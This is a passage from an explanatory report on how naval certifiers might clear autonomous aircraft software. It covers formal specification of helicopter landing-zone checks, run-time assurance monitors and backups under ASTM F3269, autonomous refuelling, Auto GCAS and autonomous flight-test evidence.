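| E. Descend | Keeps checking SWEEP until touchdown | Landed | Fly the escape route, then go to A |

They then listed the possible results in a table to check whether the specification is consistent, meaning that no combination of results leads to two different outcomes, and complete, meaning that every combination leads to some outcome. This check can find contradictions and gaps among the listed results, but not an event that nobody listed. For example, the helicopter might be unable to climb away if an engine lost power during the descent, but the state machine has no state for a failed escape.

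The next step was to express the requirements as propositions, statements that are either true or false. With ∧ for "and", they amount to:

safe landing = suitable zone ∧ suitable conditions ∧ suitable approach

suitable zone = size ∧ slope ∧ no obstructions

suitable conditions = altitude ∧ wind ∧ power ∧ way in ∧ way out

suitable approach = SWEEP valid to the hover point ∧ SWEEP valid to touchdown

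Costello and Xu entered these in PVS, the theorem prover that NASA Langley also uses. One of their lemmas states that if the elevation or the wind is out of limits, the zone is not valid. The proof is easy because an "and" statement is false if any part of it is false. The lemma would still be true if somebody had mistyped the crosswind limit as 50 knots instead of 5.

Finally, they turned the specification into a flow chart for software developers, with eight assessments to make before the approach. The limits below are theirs and apply to a restricted H-60 envelope. The football field example is also theirs, but most of its figures here are invented. The forest clearing example is entirely invented.

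| Assessment | Limit | Football field | Forest clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size | A circle 75 ft across | Pass: 210 by 160 ft | Pass: 120 ft across |
| 2. Slope | 5° forward or aft, 2° to either side | Pass: 1° | Pass: 1° |
| 3. Obstructions | None in the circle that would hinder a safe landing | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 | Pass: 6 knots, straight ahead | Fail: crosswind of 6 knots |
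| 5. Power | At least 10% to spare | Pass: 25% | Pass: 14% |
| 6. Elevation | Below 3,000 ft | Pass: sea level | Pass: 1,800 ft |
| 7. Way in | A valid route to the hover point | Pass | Pass, on one heading only |
| 8. Escape route | A valid route back to the start | Pass | Pass |
| Result | 11111111 | 11111111 | 11101111 |

The goalposts rule out the ends of the football field, leaving the part between the 15-yard lines. A 75 ft circle fits there if its centre lies within a rectangle of 135 by 85 ft. The clearance would let the software choose any point in that rectangle. A certifier could not predict which point, but would know that every point meets the limits. If a pickup truck drove onto the field during the approach, the helicopter would fly its escape route and start again at state A.

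Trees leave only one approach heading into the clearing, and a 12-knot wind blows at 30° to it. The headwind is 12 × cos 30° = 10.4 knots, which is acceptable, but the crosswind is 12 × sin 30° = 6 knots, which is too high. The software therefore rejects the clearing and looks for another zone until the aircraft's fuel runs down to the reserve. If it had measured the wind's angle as 24°, it would have calculated a crosswind of 4.9 knots and accepted the same clearing.

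Costello and Xu require a headwind of at least 2 knots, so their limits would reject their football field, where they describe the wind as calm. A pilot would be unlikely to reject an empty field because the air was still. The size limit also looks doubtful. They equate the 75 ft circle with 1.5 times the "rotor arch", but if that means the rotor's diameter, which is nearly 54 ft on an H-60, the circle should be about 80 ft across. PVS could not have caught either problem, because the model represents size and wind only as true or false.

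### What the checks proved

Costello and Xu ran the PVS model on 11 hypothetical landing zones. The first satisfied all ten supporting propositions, and each of the others failed exactly one. The model accepted only the first. These 11 cases are enough to show that each proposition can change the outcome by itself, which DO-178C also requires tests to show for the conditions in level A software.

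The eight assessments have 2^8 = 256 possible outcomes, and only the outcome with eight passes permits a landing. Costello listed all 256. He and Xu concede that such a table may seem trivial, but say that a technical area expert would use it as an artifact when accepting risk. The table shows that nobody forgot a combination, such as good ground with too little power. But a single outcome covers many real places. A field on the wrong side of a border could pass all eight assessments, and so could a marsh or a lake with thin ice, because none checks whether the ground will bear the helicopter's weight.

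The result is therefore conditional. If every assessment is correct, software that follows the protocol exactly will not land in a zone that breaks one of these limits. Costello and Xu say plainly that their analysis is "not a formal verification of the software". Even a formal verification of the specification would need more explicit definitions than true and false, and somebody would have to validate the assumptions. The main ones are that:

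- the fuel system works and the software reads it correctly;
- somebody has programmed the right limits;
- the software can tell a dangerous obstruction from a harmless one;
- it knows its own altitude;
- it can monitor the zone continuously until touchdown;
- weather or a malfunction has not degraded the sensors so far that the software lacks adequate situational awareness.

### How much judgment the protocol contains

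Costello and Xu showed the protocol to four naval commanders authorized to qualify helicopter aircraft commanders. All four agreed that, if the assumptions were valid, the assessments would be enough to qualify the software for this task. Their opinion carries some weight because officers like them make the same decision about pilots. But they had also helped develop the requirements, so they were partly reviewing their own work, and they were judging a flow chart instead of landings.

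The squadron leaders Costello interviewed were more doubtful. They thought a vehicle could be programmed for simple tasks, but hesitated to believe it could perform as a qualified commander in unplanned situations. The two views are compatible, because the assumptions exclude most of what could unexpectedly go wrong.

Costello and Xu say that the assumptions contain judgment calls, though they acknowledge that the mission may look like a simple decision tree. Going through SWEEP item by item shows where those judgment calls ended up.

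| Item | What the protocol settles | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Size and obstructions | How large the clear area must be | Which objects are dangerous |
| Slope | The steepest permitted angles | Whether the limits suit the helicopter's load and the conditions that day |
| Wind | Whether the measured wind is within limits | How the wind will shift near the ground |
| Elevation | The highest permitted zone | Almost nothing |
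| Escape route | That there must be one | Whether an urgent mission justifies landing without one |
| Power | The margin to keep | Whether the engines will deliver the expected power |

The protocol captures the numerical comparisons and requires the software to complete every check, repeat the checks during the approach, and break off if one fails. This is useful because a tired pilot may skip a step.

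A fixed rule has replaced the pilot's judgment about the escape route. The rule is stricter than current practice, so the helicopter would not pick up a dying Marine from a zone with no way out. The judgment about obstructions must still be made outside the model, which contains a proposition that the zone is clear but nothing that helps to tell a tumbleweed from a bush.

Moving a judgment to a lower level can still help, because Costello and Xu treat each top-level assumption as a requirement at a lower level. For example, the team that builds the obstacle detector might have to show that it finds 99% of bushes taller than 2 ft from a height of 200 ft, which testers can check. But somebody has to choose the 2 ft threshold and the list of dangerous objects, and that list will be incomplete.

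Another way is to have people score the results. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes scoring a system's behaviour against a "normative oracle", an independent standard of good and bad behaviour. The standard need not contain the best answer in advance. For example, choosing a path through rough ground may be hard, but anyone can see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. The standard may also consist entirely of experts' opinions, so experienced pilots could score the spots the software picks without first defining a good spot. Their scores would be evidence about the zones tested, but a certifier would still have to decide how far they apply to other zones.

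### Matching a pilot, or never doing certain things

One possible standard requires the software to perform as a qualified pilot would. Costello reports the hypothesis that the Navy will require this before it grants a clearance. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Webster and colleagues pursued a similar goal of "human equivalence" in their first study of the Rules of the Air.

The standard covers the whole task, including parts that nobody has written down, and commanding officers already know how to apply it to people. It also takes reasons into account, since an oral board can ask candidates why they acted as they did. Fisher and colleagues point out that a certifier may need to know why a system did something. For example, a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit is different from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

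Pilots differ, and nobody can yet state their skill formally. Software could match pilots on average and still make mistakes that no pilot would make, such as landing on thin ice. Pilots' own record may not be good enough either, given the fatal mishaps in unprepared zones. Costello and Xu go beyond equivalence with pilots and demand proof that the software can complete SWEEP accurately every time.

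They also argue for a different standard, under which the evidence shows what the software will not do. Certifiers could then accept behaviour they cannot predict exactly, because the proof rules out dangerous behaviour. A prohibition is also easier to state and prove than equivalence with a pilot.

A list of prohibitions does not define what the aircraft should achieve. Tate and colleagues note that any claim about a system's dependability breaks down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. Software that rejected every landing zone and flew home would break none of the protocol's prohibitions, but the helicopter would never reach the Marines waiting for it.

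Sogokon and colleagues describe a common way to combine the two, called a reach-avoid specification. For a landing it could be

◇[0,T] landed ∧ □[0,T] safe

which means that the helicopter lands within time T and stays safe throughout. No aircraft can promise this everywhere, because some areas have no suitable zone. A fairer requirement might be that where qualified pilots find an acceptable zone, the software finds one within ten minutes in at least 90% of cases. Certifiers could thus use prohibitions to limit the harm and pilots as the measure of whether the software is useful.

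Tate and colleagues would also narrow the claim, by licensing a system for particular missions and conditions. They proposed this in work for the Air Force Research Laboratory at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. In their example, a reconnaissance drone first gets a licence for light winds over flat terrain. It then needs separate licences for heavier winds and for obstructed terrain before it can get one for general operations. A later IDA summary adds that an authority might license only certain combinations of people and machines.

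The landing software's first licence could similarly cover only landings on football fields with no passengers aboard. This would avoid having to claim that the software matches a pilot in general, but someone would still have to recognise when a field no longer meets the licence's conditions.

### Writing requirements for an interception

A bad landing mainly endangers the helicopter and the people in or near it, but a bad response to an interception by a foreign fighter can also cause a dispute between governments. The task in Costello's dissertation most similar to responding to an interception is keeping aircraft that cannot defend themselves away from threats. When a threatening aircraft comes within one agreed range, the crew withdraws but continues the mission as far as possible (a "retrograde"). At another, the crew leaves to survive (a "scram"). Comparing two distances is simple,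 but Costello counts this as a judgment task because the crew must decide how much to trust its range information.

Suppose that a fighter comes alongside the invented surveillance aircraft 15 nautical miles off a foreign coast. For the first step, the Navy would interview pilots who have experienced interceptions. It would also need lawyers and diplomats, whom Costello's method does not mention. A first draft, with invented figures, might contain three rules:

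1. If a collision is likely, avoid it.
2. If a fighter is within 1,000 ft, hold course and speed so that its pilot can predict what the aircraft will do.
3. If a fighter is within 1 nautical mile, turn away from the coast and withdraw.

Costello's consistency check would find a fault in this draft. A fighter within 1,000 ft is also within 1 nautical mile, so the software would have to both hold its course and turn. The engineers can fix this by having the software apply the first rule that fits, and continue its patrol if none does, so that every situation has exactly one outcome.

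The corrected rules are still poor. An aircraft flying at 240 knots straight towards a border 3 nautical miles away will cross it in 45 seconds if it holds its course. Interceptions can last far longer, as the one over the Black Sea did. The engineers therefore need to add a rule, directly after the one about collisions, that the aircraft must turn gently away when it is about to reach a border.

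The third rule has a different weakness, which is that a government could drive the surveillance aircraft away by sending a fighter each time. The software could be proved to follow its rules perfectly, and the Navy would still lose the use of the area. Officials might prefer the aircraft to withdraw only after a set time, or when a person orders it.

| Requirement | Can engineers check it? | What somebody must decide first |
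|---|---|---|
| Stay out of foreign airspace unless a collision is likely | Yes, if the aircraft knows its position | That avoiding a collision comes first |
| Make no sudden movements near a fighter | Yes, as limits on bank angle and changes of speed | The limits |
| Never land at a foreign airfield | Yes | Whether there are exceptions |
| Record the encounter | Yes | What to record and when to send it |
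| Answer radio warnings | Partly: the software can send a prepared message within 30 seconds | The wording, and who handles an unexpected question |
| Withdraw if the fighter becomes threatening | Only if "threatening" means a distance, speed or time | The figures for this coast and this week |
| Avoid provoking the other government | No | How that government is likely to react |

Officials can make much of the judgment in the last column before take-off. Those who approve the mission can set the distances and times for that coast, and can explain their choice later if something goes wrong. In the landing example, by contrast, the software has to decide during the flight whether an object is dangerous, and no officer sees the decision. A certifier could therefore ask, for each assumption on the list, who makes the decision and when. Nobody can judge in advance what a particular fighter pilot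 intends, so either a person has to do so over the data link during the interception, or the Navy has to accept that the software will apply the same rule whatever the pilot intends.

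## Limiting what the aircraft may do by monitoring it in flight

A computer can check a rule about distance or speed many times a second during a flight. Run-time assurance uses such checks to make software acceptable even when nobody can fully verify it beforehand. If the software is about to break a rule, a trusted monitor can switch control to a simpler backup. The method works well when the aircraft can measure a limit, such as distance from a border, and the backup can bring the aircraft back within it, but it works poorly for limits that depend on what a foreign crew thinks the aircraft is doing.

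### The four main parts

Suppose that a neural network plans the route of the invented surveillance aircraft, and that the Navy wants assurance that the aircraft will stay out of foreign airspace. The system would have four main parts:

- The untrusted controller is the neural network, which directs the aircraft nearly all the time.
- The monitor compares the aircraft's position, speed and heading with the border.
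- The switch passes on the commands of exactly one controller, as the monitor directs.
- The backup controller does something simple and predictable, such as turning away from the coast at a fixed bank angle.

A monitor can also watch the software itself. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation of Collins Aerospace's work for the Pentagon research agency DARPA, lists four things to check: the learned software's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole aircraft. Checking the state of the aircraft suits a certifier best because the monitor can catch an error without identifying its cause.

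In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace run-time assurance to the "simplex architecture" that control engineers proposed in 1998. Airliners use a version of it. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one, which uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within that design's limits.

Run-time assurance moves the work of verification from the untrusted controller to the monitor, switch and backup. Nagarajan and colleagues would require these three parts to meet the highest assurance level if an error by the neural network could destroy the aircraft. This saves effort only if the parts are much simpler than the network, and Cofer asks whether engineers can always make them that simple. A border monitor needs only a map and some geometry, but a monitor for the H-60's landing spot would have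 to tell a tumbleweed from a bush, the same task that the main software is not trusted to do.

### Safe states and recoverable states

The safe set contains every state in which the aircraft is within its limits. For the border, that means every position outside foreign airspace, at any speed and on any heading. The recoverable set is smaller because it contains only the safe states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe from then on.

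Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft flies at 240 knots (405 ft/s) and that the backup turns it at a bank angle of 30° in still air. The radius of the turn is

v² / (g × tan 30°) = 405² / (32.2 × 0.577) ≈ 8,800 ft

or about 1.45 nautical miles. If the backup needs 5 seconds to take over and start the turn, the aircraft covers another third of a mile. An aircraft heading straight for the border therefore needs about 1.8 nautical miles to avoid crossing it. At 1 mile it is still in the safe set, but it has left the recoverable set and will cross the border whatever the backup does. An aircraft flying parallel to the border at the same distance is still recoverable. A 40-knot wind towards the coast would add at least 0.4 miles to the room that the turn requires.

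The monitor should therefore switch to the backup when the predicted state would leave the recoverable set:

switch if Reach(x, T) ⊄ R

Here x is the current state, T is the time until the monitor checks again, Reach(x, T) is the set of states that the untrusted controller could bring about in that time, and R is the recoverable set. The symbol ⊄ means that at least one of those states lies outside R.

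The rule doesn't require anyone to predict what the neural network will do. The safety theorem in *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, assumes only that the untrusted controller's commands fall within a known range. For the surveillance aircraft, a certifier would need to know the steepest turn and the highest speed that the network can command, and could then assume that it might issue any command within those limits.

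*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if the backup takes over only when the aircraft is about to leave the safe set, inertia and delays may make it too late to prevent a violation. It also points out that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be needlessly cautious. For example, a turn at a 45° bank has a radius of 0.84 miles, so if the neural network was about to make that turn 1.2 miles from the border, the aircraft would have stayed outside. The monitor would still have switched to the backup, because it has to allow for the worst the network might do and for the backup's less steep turns.

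### What ASTM F3269 requires

The main civil guidance is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards organisation, published the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. Following the standard does not by itself clear an aircraft. A project uses it to write its own requirements, adds them to the aircraft's specification and then verifies them by ordinary engineering methods.

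The standard distinguishes two limits. The predefined bounds, such as the border, are limits the aircraft must never cross. The trigger threshold lies inside them, and the monitor acts when the aircraft reaches it. This gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome under the standard | Example for the surveillance aircraft |
|---|---|
| The aircraft stays within the threshold | It patrols well clear of the border under the neural network's control |
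| It crosses the threshold, and the backup brings it back | The backup turns it out to sea, and the network resumes control |
| It crosses the threshold, and the backup keeps it within the bounds but cannot return control | The network keeps commanding turns towards the coast, so the backup flies the rest of the mission |
| It breaks the bounds | The wind carries it over the border during the backup's turn, so the system has failed |

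ASTM also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, which the standard defines as

coverage = (states that some backup can handle) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect a problem)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both sets. Read literally, the formula would also count a state in which the monitor detects one danger and the backup handles a different one. Nagarajan and colleagues rule this out by asking for a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup at every point. The designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside its coverage. If the border monitor relies on satellite positioning, for instance, the coverage excludes areas with heavy jamming. The programme can add a monitor that works without satellites, or forbid flights in those areas.

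Timing has to cover everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The designer must also prevent the change of controller from jolting the aircraft. The specification should state an acceptable false alarm rate. A monitor that never misses a danger is easy to build if it may take over constantly, so a certifier should ask for both the missed danger rate and the false alarm rate. The standard also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor untrusted controller.

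### An envelope for refuelling in flight

In *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, Costello and Xu apply the method to an unmanned aircraft refuelling from a tanker. They chose a single task because certification officials hesitate to take on a whole autonomous flight at once. Unmanned aircraft have done this before, in a NASA and DARPA programme in 2006 and with the X-47B in 2015, but under interim clearances and with a person in or on the loop. Costello and Xu want a method that could lead to a permanent clearance.

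A Navy tanker trails a hose that ends in a drogue, a basket 24 inches across with a coupler at its centre. The receiving aircraft has to push the tip of its probe into the coupler. Behind an F/A-18 tanker, Costello and Xu assume that the drogue hangs 42 ft behind the end of the refuelling pod and 5 ft below it. The aircraft would proceed as follows:

1. It moves to the pre-contact point, 5 to 20 ft directly behind the drogue, with the help of a data link and satellite positioning.
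2. Its vision software looks for the drogue, but may accept only an object inside a corridor around the expected position. The corridor has a radius of 5 ft, and its ends lie 10 ft from the nominal point. The software must ignore anything outside it, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.
3. The aircraft moves forward while the monitor tracks the present and predicted position of the probe tip. The tip must stay inside a cone that narrows to the coupler, which is 8 inches in diameter.
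4. If the tip would leave the cone, the aircraft slows down, returns to the pre-contact point and can try again.
5. After contact, the aircraft pushes the drogue forward by about 10 ft, and fuel begins to flow.

Costello and Xu call the two shapes the "corridor of autonomy" and the "cone of happiness", and leave the cone's dimensions to flight testing. The corridor's position also needs checking, because they measure it from the "optimal refueling point", which they elsewhere place about 10 ft forward of the contact position. That would put the trailing drogue at the very end of the corridor, and the software might have to reject a real drogue that drifted back a few inches.

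The probe tip has to reach the coupler with less than 4 inches of error. Costello and Xu also assume that satellite positioning can locate a point relative to the tanker to within 4 inches. That is accurate enough for a corridor with a 5 ft radius, but at the coupler it would use up the entire tolerance. The aircraft therefore has to rely on its vision software for the last few feet.

If the vision software places the coupler a foot too far to the left, the aircraft will steer a foot to the left, and a monitor that uses the same estimate will calculate that the probe tip is safely inside the cone. The satellite check won't catch the error either, because an estimate that is off by one foot is still well inside the corridor. The probe would strike the rim of the drogue. The monitor needs another way to measure the coupler's position, or at least a way to test the uncertainty in the vision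 software's estimate.

The aircraft also needs room to stop. As an illustration, with figures that are not Costello and Xu's, suppose that it closes on the drogue at 5 ft/s, takes 0.4 seconds to react and then decelerates at 4 ft/s². Before it stops closing, it travels

5 × 0.4 + 5² / (2 × 4) = 2 + 3.1 ≈ 5 ft

A monitor that detects a problem 4 ft from the drogue would act too late to prevent contact. The manoeuvre takes 1.65 seconds, during which a drogue drifting sideways at only 3 inches per second moves about 5 inches, more than the tolerance. At a closing speed of 3 ft/s, the stopping distance falls to 2.3 ft, so the cone should depend on speed as well as position.

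Costello and Xu generated and analysed no datasets, so their proposal is a design without test results. They write that flight clearance experts from the Defense Department, NASA and industry considered the approach a likely way to clear a limited envelope. They also write that emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion must be evaluated before the fleet could use it.

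Refuelling is still a sensible place to start. The tanker's crew is cooperative, the limits are short distances, and dropping back is nearly always safe. The Navy could learn how often the monitor intervenes without putting the aircraft near a foreign border.

### What has flown

The best evidence from operational service comes from the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system, and that the Air Force fielded it in 2014. Auto GCAS lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent. It then gives control to an autopilot, which flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

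In ASTM's example, the untrusted controller is the pilot. Under the standard, a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree, but a pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. Naval clearances are based on the opposite assumption, that a qualified pilot will make up for the machine's failures.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. Naval certifiers will therefore have their own experience of software that takes control of an aircraft from a qualified pilot.

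The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can take over from an unpredictable controller in time. The public record is weaker on nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot is in no danger. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published a rate. The rate matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy radar.

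A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that such a system cannot prevent. Taiwan's air force lost an F-16V in January 2026 and plans to have Auto GCAS on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If such a failure affected the flight controls or the data Auto GCAS needs, the system might not have helped.

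The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to avoid automatically, because it is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is almost always the right response. Defense Daily reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin are trying to extend the idea to surface-to-air missiles in a project called Have Remy. That is much harder, because the missile moves and a turn away from one launcher may lead towards another.

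Recent flight tests have involved software closer to what the Navy would have to certify. In April 2026, AI flew the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force modified for research, through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, by Lockheed Martin's count as reported in El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the test team tried out safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such limits closely resemble a clearance envelope, but the release does not report how many times the software approached a limit or how many times the rules stopped it.

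Stassis (2026) reported in July, in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, that the Air Force has also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests of other F-16s that it modified so that AI agents can fly them. Nagarajan and colleagues note that autonomous flight test programmes commonly use a human safety pilot as the backup for any unexpected behaviour. Such flights can show how well the software and the monitor work, but they provide little evidence about how an automatic backup would perform without a pilot to take over.

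### Bad data, faults and intrusion

A monitor is only as reliable as the data it receives, so ASTM adds a fifth part to the system, an input manager that checks the data before the monitor and the backup use them. It can reject a compass heading of 400°, because headings run from 0° to 360°. It can also compare sensors with one another and with earlier readings. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one is harder to catch, because every reading looks plausible.

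Cofer describes a demonstration that used several sources of data to reduce this problem. A neural network estimated the position of a runway's centre line from camera images and steered an aircraft along it. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for example with only morning images, and then used it in the afternoon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. When the network steered badly, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft.

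These monitors were not completely independent. The image-based estimate could reset the satellite-based one, and the inertial monitor started from whichever of the two was better, so an error in one could spread to the others. For the surveillance aircraft, a certifier should ask what each position estimate starts from and how long the inertial estimate stays accurate enough after jamming begins.

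If the neural network and the monitor share a computer, a single hardware fault, such as a power failure, can stop both. In the NASA test system that Neogi and colleagues describe, the software that assesses risks and selects a fallback runs separately from the commercial autopilot. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures in the trusted parts as well, since a monitor that has failed silently looks the same as one that has detected no problem.

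An intruder could alter the map of the border without touching the neural network, and the monitor would then enforce the wrong line. A foreign government could also exploit a correctly working monitor by sending a false satellite signal that makes the aircraft appear closer to the coast than it is. This could trigger the backup and drive the aircraft away from an area where it had a right to be.

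### Repeated switching

Suppose a storm lies seaward of the surveillance aircraft. The neural network turns the aircraft towards the coast to avoid the storm, the backup turns it back out to sea, and the monitor returns control to the network, which turns towards the coast again. Engineers call this rapid switching between the network and the backup "chattering". ASTM tells designers to prevent it but does not specify how.

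*SOTER* solves this by returning control to the untrusted controller only in a smaller region, well inside the recoverable set, so that it can keep control for at least one full checking interval. If the backup takes control 2 miles from the border, for example, the monitor might wait until the aircraft is 5 miles away before handing control back. At 240 knots, the aircraft then needs at least 45 seconds to fly back to the point where the backup would intervene again.

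This slows the switching without removing its cause. On a foreign radar, the aircraft would appear to approach the border every few minutes and turn away at the last moment, which would look like a deliberate test of air defences. The Navy could allow two attempts and then have the backup fly the aircraft home. A limit would make sense for refuelling too, since each failed approach to the drogue uses fuel.

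*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoided chattering by considering only backups that never return control. In a flight simulator, its learned switching rule consistently outperformed one designed by hand. But a learned rule is harder to verify, and the switching decision is among the things a certifier most needs to trust.

### When the fallback itself causes harm

The backup, though meant to be safe, can cause problems of its own. Stopping is a poor fallback on a runway where another aircraft may be about to land, and Collins Aerospace's engineers added the slow setting partly to avoid unnecessary stops. Near a foreign coast, an action can be safe for the aircraft and still cause a dispute.

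Neogi and colleagues list five automatic fallbacks for a small unmanned aircraft on a short flight. The list is reasonable for a delivery drone, but each fallback needs a further rule when applied to the surveillance aircraft.

| Fallback | What could go wrong near a foreign coast | A rule the Navy could set before take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base and land | The direct route crosses a foreign headland | Follow a stored route over the open sea |
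| Land at the nearest prepared site | The site is a foreign military airfield, like Lingshui in 2001 | Use only airfields on an approved list |
| Land at the nearest unprepared site | A foreign government recovers the aircraft and its equipment | Ditch in deep water instead |
| End the flight immediately | The aircraft comes down in foreign waters or beside a foreign ship | First fly away from the coast, if it can still fly |
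| Hold position | An aeroplane has to circle, and at a 30° bank the circle is 2.9 miles across | Circle only at a set distance from the border |

These rules can also conflict, and ASTM requires a priority scheme for choosing when more than one backup is available. The standard suggests picking the backup with the lowest-risk outcome. This could produce a bad choice under the usual American severity ratings, in which ditching an aircraft worth more than $10 million is Catastrophic and a border crossing that hurts nobody is Negligible. An engineer who followed those ratings would program the aircraft to cross the border. This is a practical reason to rate diplomatic harm before anyone designs the backup.

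Adding up the risks can also mislead. Neogi and colleagues consider an aircraft that faces two hazards at once, only one of which could kill people. One fallback greatly reduces the deadly hazard, and the other moderately reduces both. The second may reduce the total risk more but still leave a risk of death that the first would have removed.

Sometimes no fallback satisfies every limit. Suppose a foreign fighter is flying close to the seaward side of the surveillance aircraft as it nears the border. The backup's standard turn away from the coast would take the aircraft into the fighter, and turning the other way would take it into foreign airspace. The aircraft is still within both limits, but it has left the recoverable set for the two limits together. A programme that checked the border monitor and the collision monitor separately could miss this, because each monitor would have passed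 its own tests.

If avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing the border, as in the rules for an interception, the aircraft may cross the border when it cannot do both. Designers can also prevent such conflicts by keeping the aircraft farther from the border. At 15 nautical miles from the coast, the aircraft is 3 miles from the border and needs 1.8 miles to turn round, which leaves 1.2 miles for avoiding traffic on the coastal side. At 30 miles from the coast, it has more than 16 miles for this.

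### Which diplomatic limits fit an envelope

The first condition Neogi and colleagues set for run-time assurance is that somebody can clearly specify the property to monitor. The aircraft must also be able to measure that property, and a backup must be able to preserve it. Some diplomatic limits meet these conditions much better than others. The distances below are invented.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Can the backup keep the aircraft within it? |
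|---|---|---|
| Stay out of foreign airspace | Own position and an agreed map | Yes, with enough room to turn |
| Never land at a foreign airfield | A list of permitted airfields | Yes, if ditching is acceptable |
| Make no steep turns near a fighter | The fighter's distance and the aircraft's own bank angle | Yes, unless a collision is likely |
| Stay 5 miles from foreign warships | The ships' positions and nationality | Usually, because the aircraft is faster |
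| Stay 1,000 ft from an intercepting fighter | The fighter's position | No, because the fighter is faster |
| Leave when a foreign controller gives a warning | Software that recognises a warning | Yes, if it recognises the warning and has a clear way out |
| Do not look hostile | The other crew's interpretation | No |

Even the simplest entry involves a political choice, because governments disagree about where some borders run. The Navy could program the most cautious line any government claims. That would reduce the risk of an incident, but it would close off areas that the United States considers open, and a fleet that never crossed a disputed line might seem to have accepted it. The monitor can enforce either line, so the officials who approve the mission have to choose one. Where the aircraft flies under due regard, they also have to make sure the border limit leaves it room to avoid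 civil traffic.

The fighter's speed creates a different problem, because a slow surveillance aircraft cannot stop a fast jet from coming close. A recoverable set exists only if the backup can preserve the limit whatever the other aircraft does, so there is none here. The Russian fighters that harassed the American drone over the Black Sea could have come just as close if the drone had carried a perfect monitor. For this limit, a clearance can guarantee only how the surveillance aircraft itself will fly while the fighter is near, such as at a steady speed and with no steep turns.

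## Flight testing, and what a passed test proves

A monitor that can keep an aircraft away from a border cannot judge whether a bush is dangerous to a helicopter. Certifiers will want to see software make that kind of judgment in flight before they approve it to do so. The fullest public record of such tests is for an autonomous helicopter that landed itself about 80 times in 2017 and 2018. It did well when testers had prepared the landing zones, but was judged unsuitable after Marines chose them.

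Costello analysed the flights in his dissertation and published a peer-reviewed version, *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, with Jewell and Xu. Jason Jewell is a test pilot at Aurora Flight Sciences, which built the system, so the analysis is not fully independent.

### The helicopter and its requirements

Aurora developed the decision software, TALOS (Tactical Aerial Logistics System), for the Office of Naval Research's AACUS (Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System) programme and installed it in a modified UH-1 helicopter. The FAA let the aircraft fly under an experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified helicopter aircraft commander was always on board. The same test pilot filled that role on all the flights Costello analysed. He monitored the software, could take the controls at any moment and was responsible for the flight's safety.

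The mission was to deliver supplies to Marines in the field. TALOS scanned the ground from about 200 ft with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and built a map of the landing area. The map marked each patch as safe, too steep or rough, occupied by an object, or too close to one. Where data were sparse, it showed what size of object might still be hidden, and TALOS filled in these gaps as the helicopter came closer.

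| Item | What the contract required | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle of 10 m radius, with another 10 m to the nearest obstacle | The rotor's radius is 7.4 m |
| Slope | Less than about 3° | The UH-1's limit is 6° |
| Obstacles | Detect and avoid an object the size of an 18-inch equipment case | Aurora's software ruled out anything 11 inches high |
| Escape route | Have a safe way out before the approach, and use it if the zone becomes unsuitable | A pilot does the same |

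TALOS also estimated the wind by comparing the control inputs with the helicopter's track over the ground. These items cover most of SWEEP, the naval pilots' landing procedure, but the flights did not test elevation or power. The size requirement of 20 m from the centre to the nearest obstacle was very cautious, since a circle of that radius has more than seven times the area of the rotor disc.

Costello reviewed 21 flights that Aurora had already made and judged them as the Navy might have, but none of this was a formal naval test. Costello treated the six flights at Quantico, a Marine base in Virginia, as developmental testing and the fifteen at Twentynine Palms, a Marine training base in the California desert, as operational testing.

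### Six flights at Quantico

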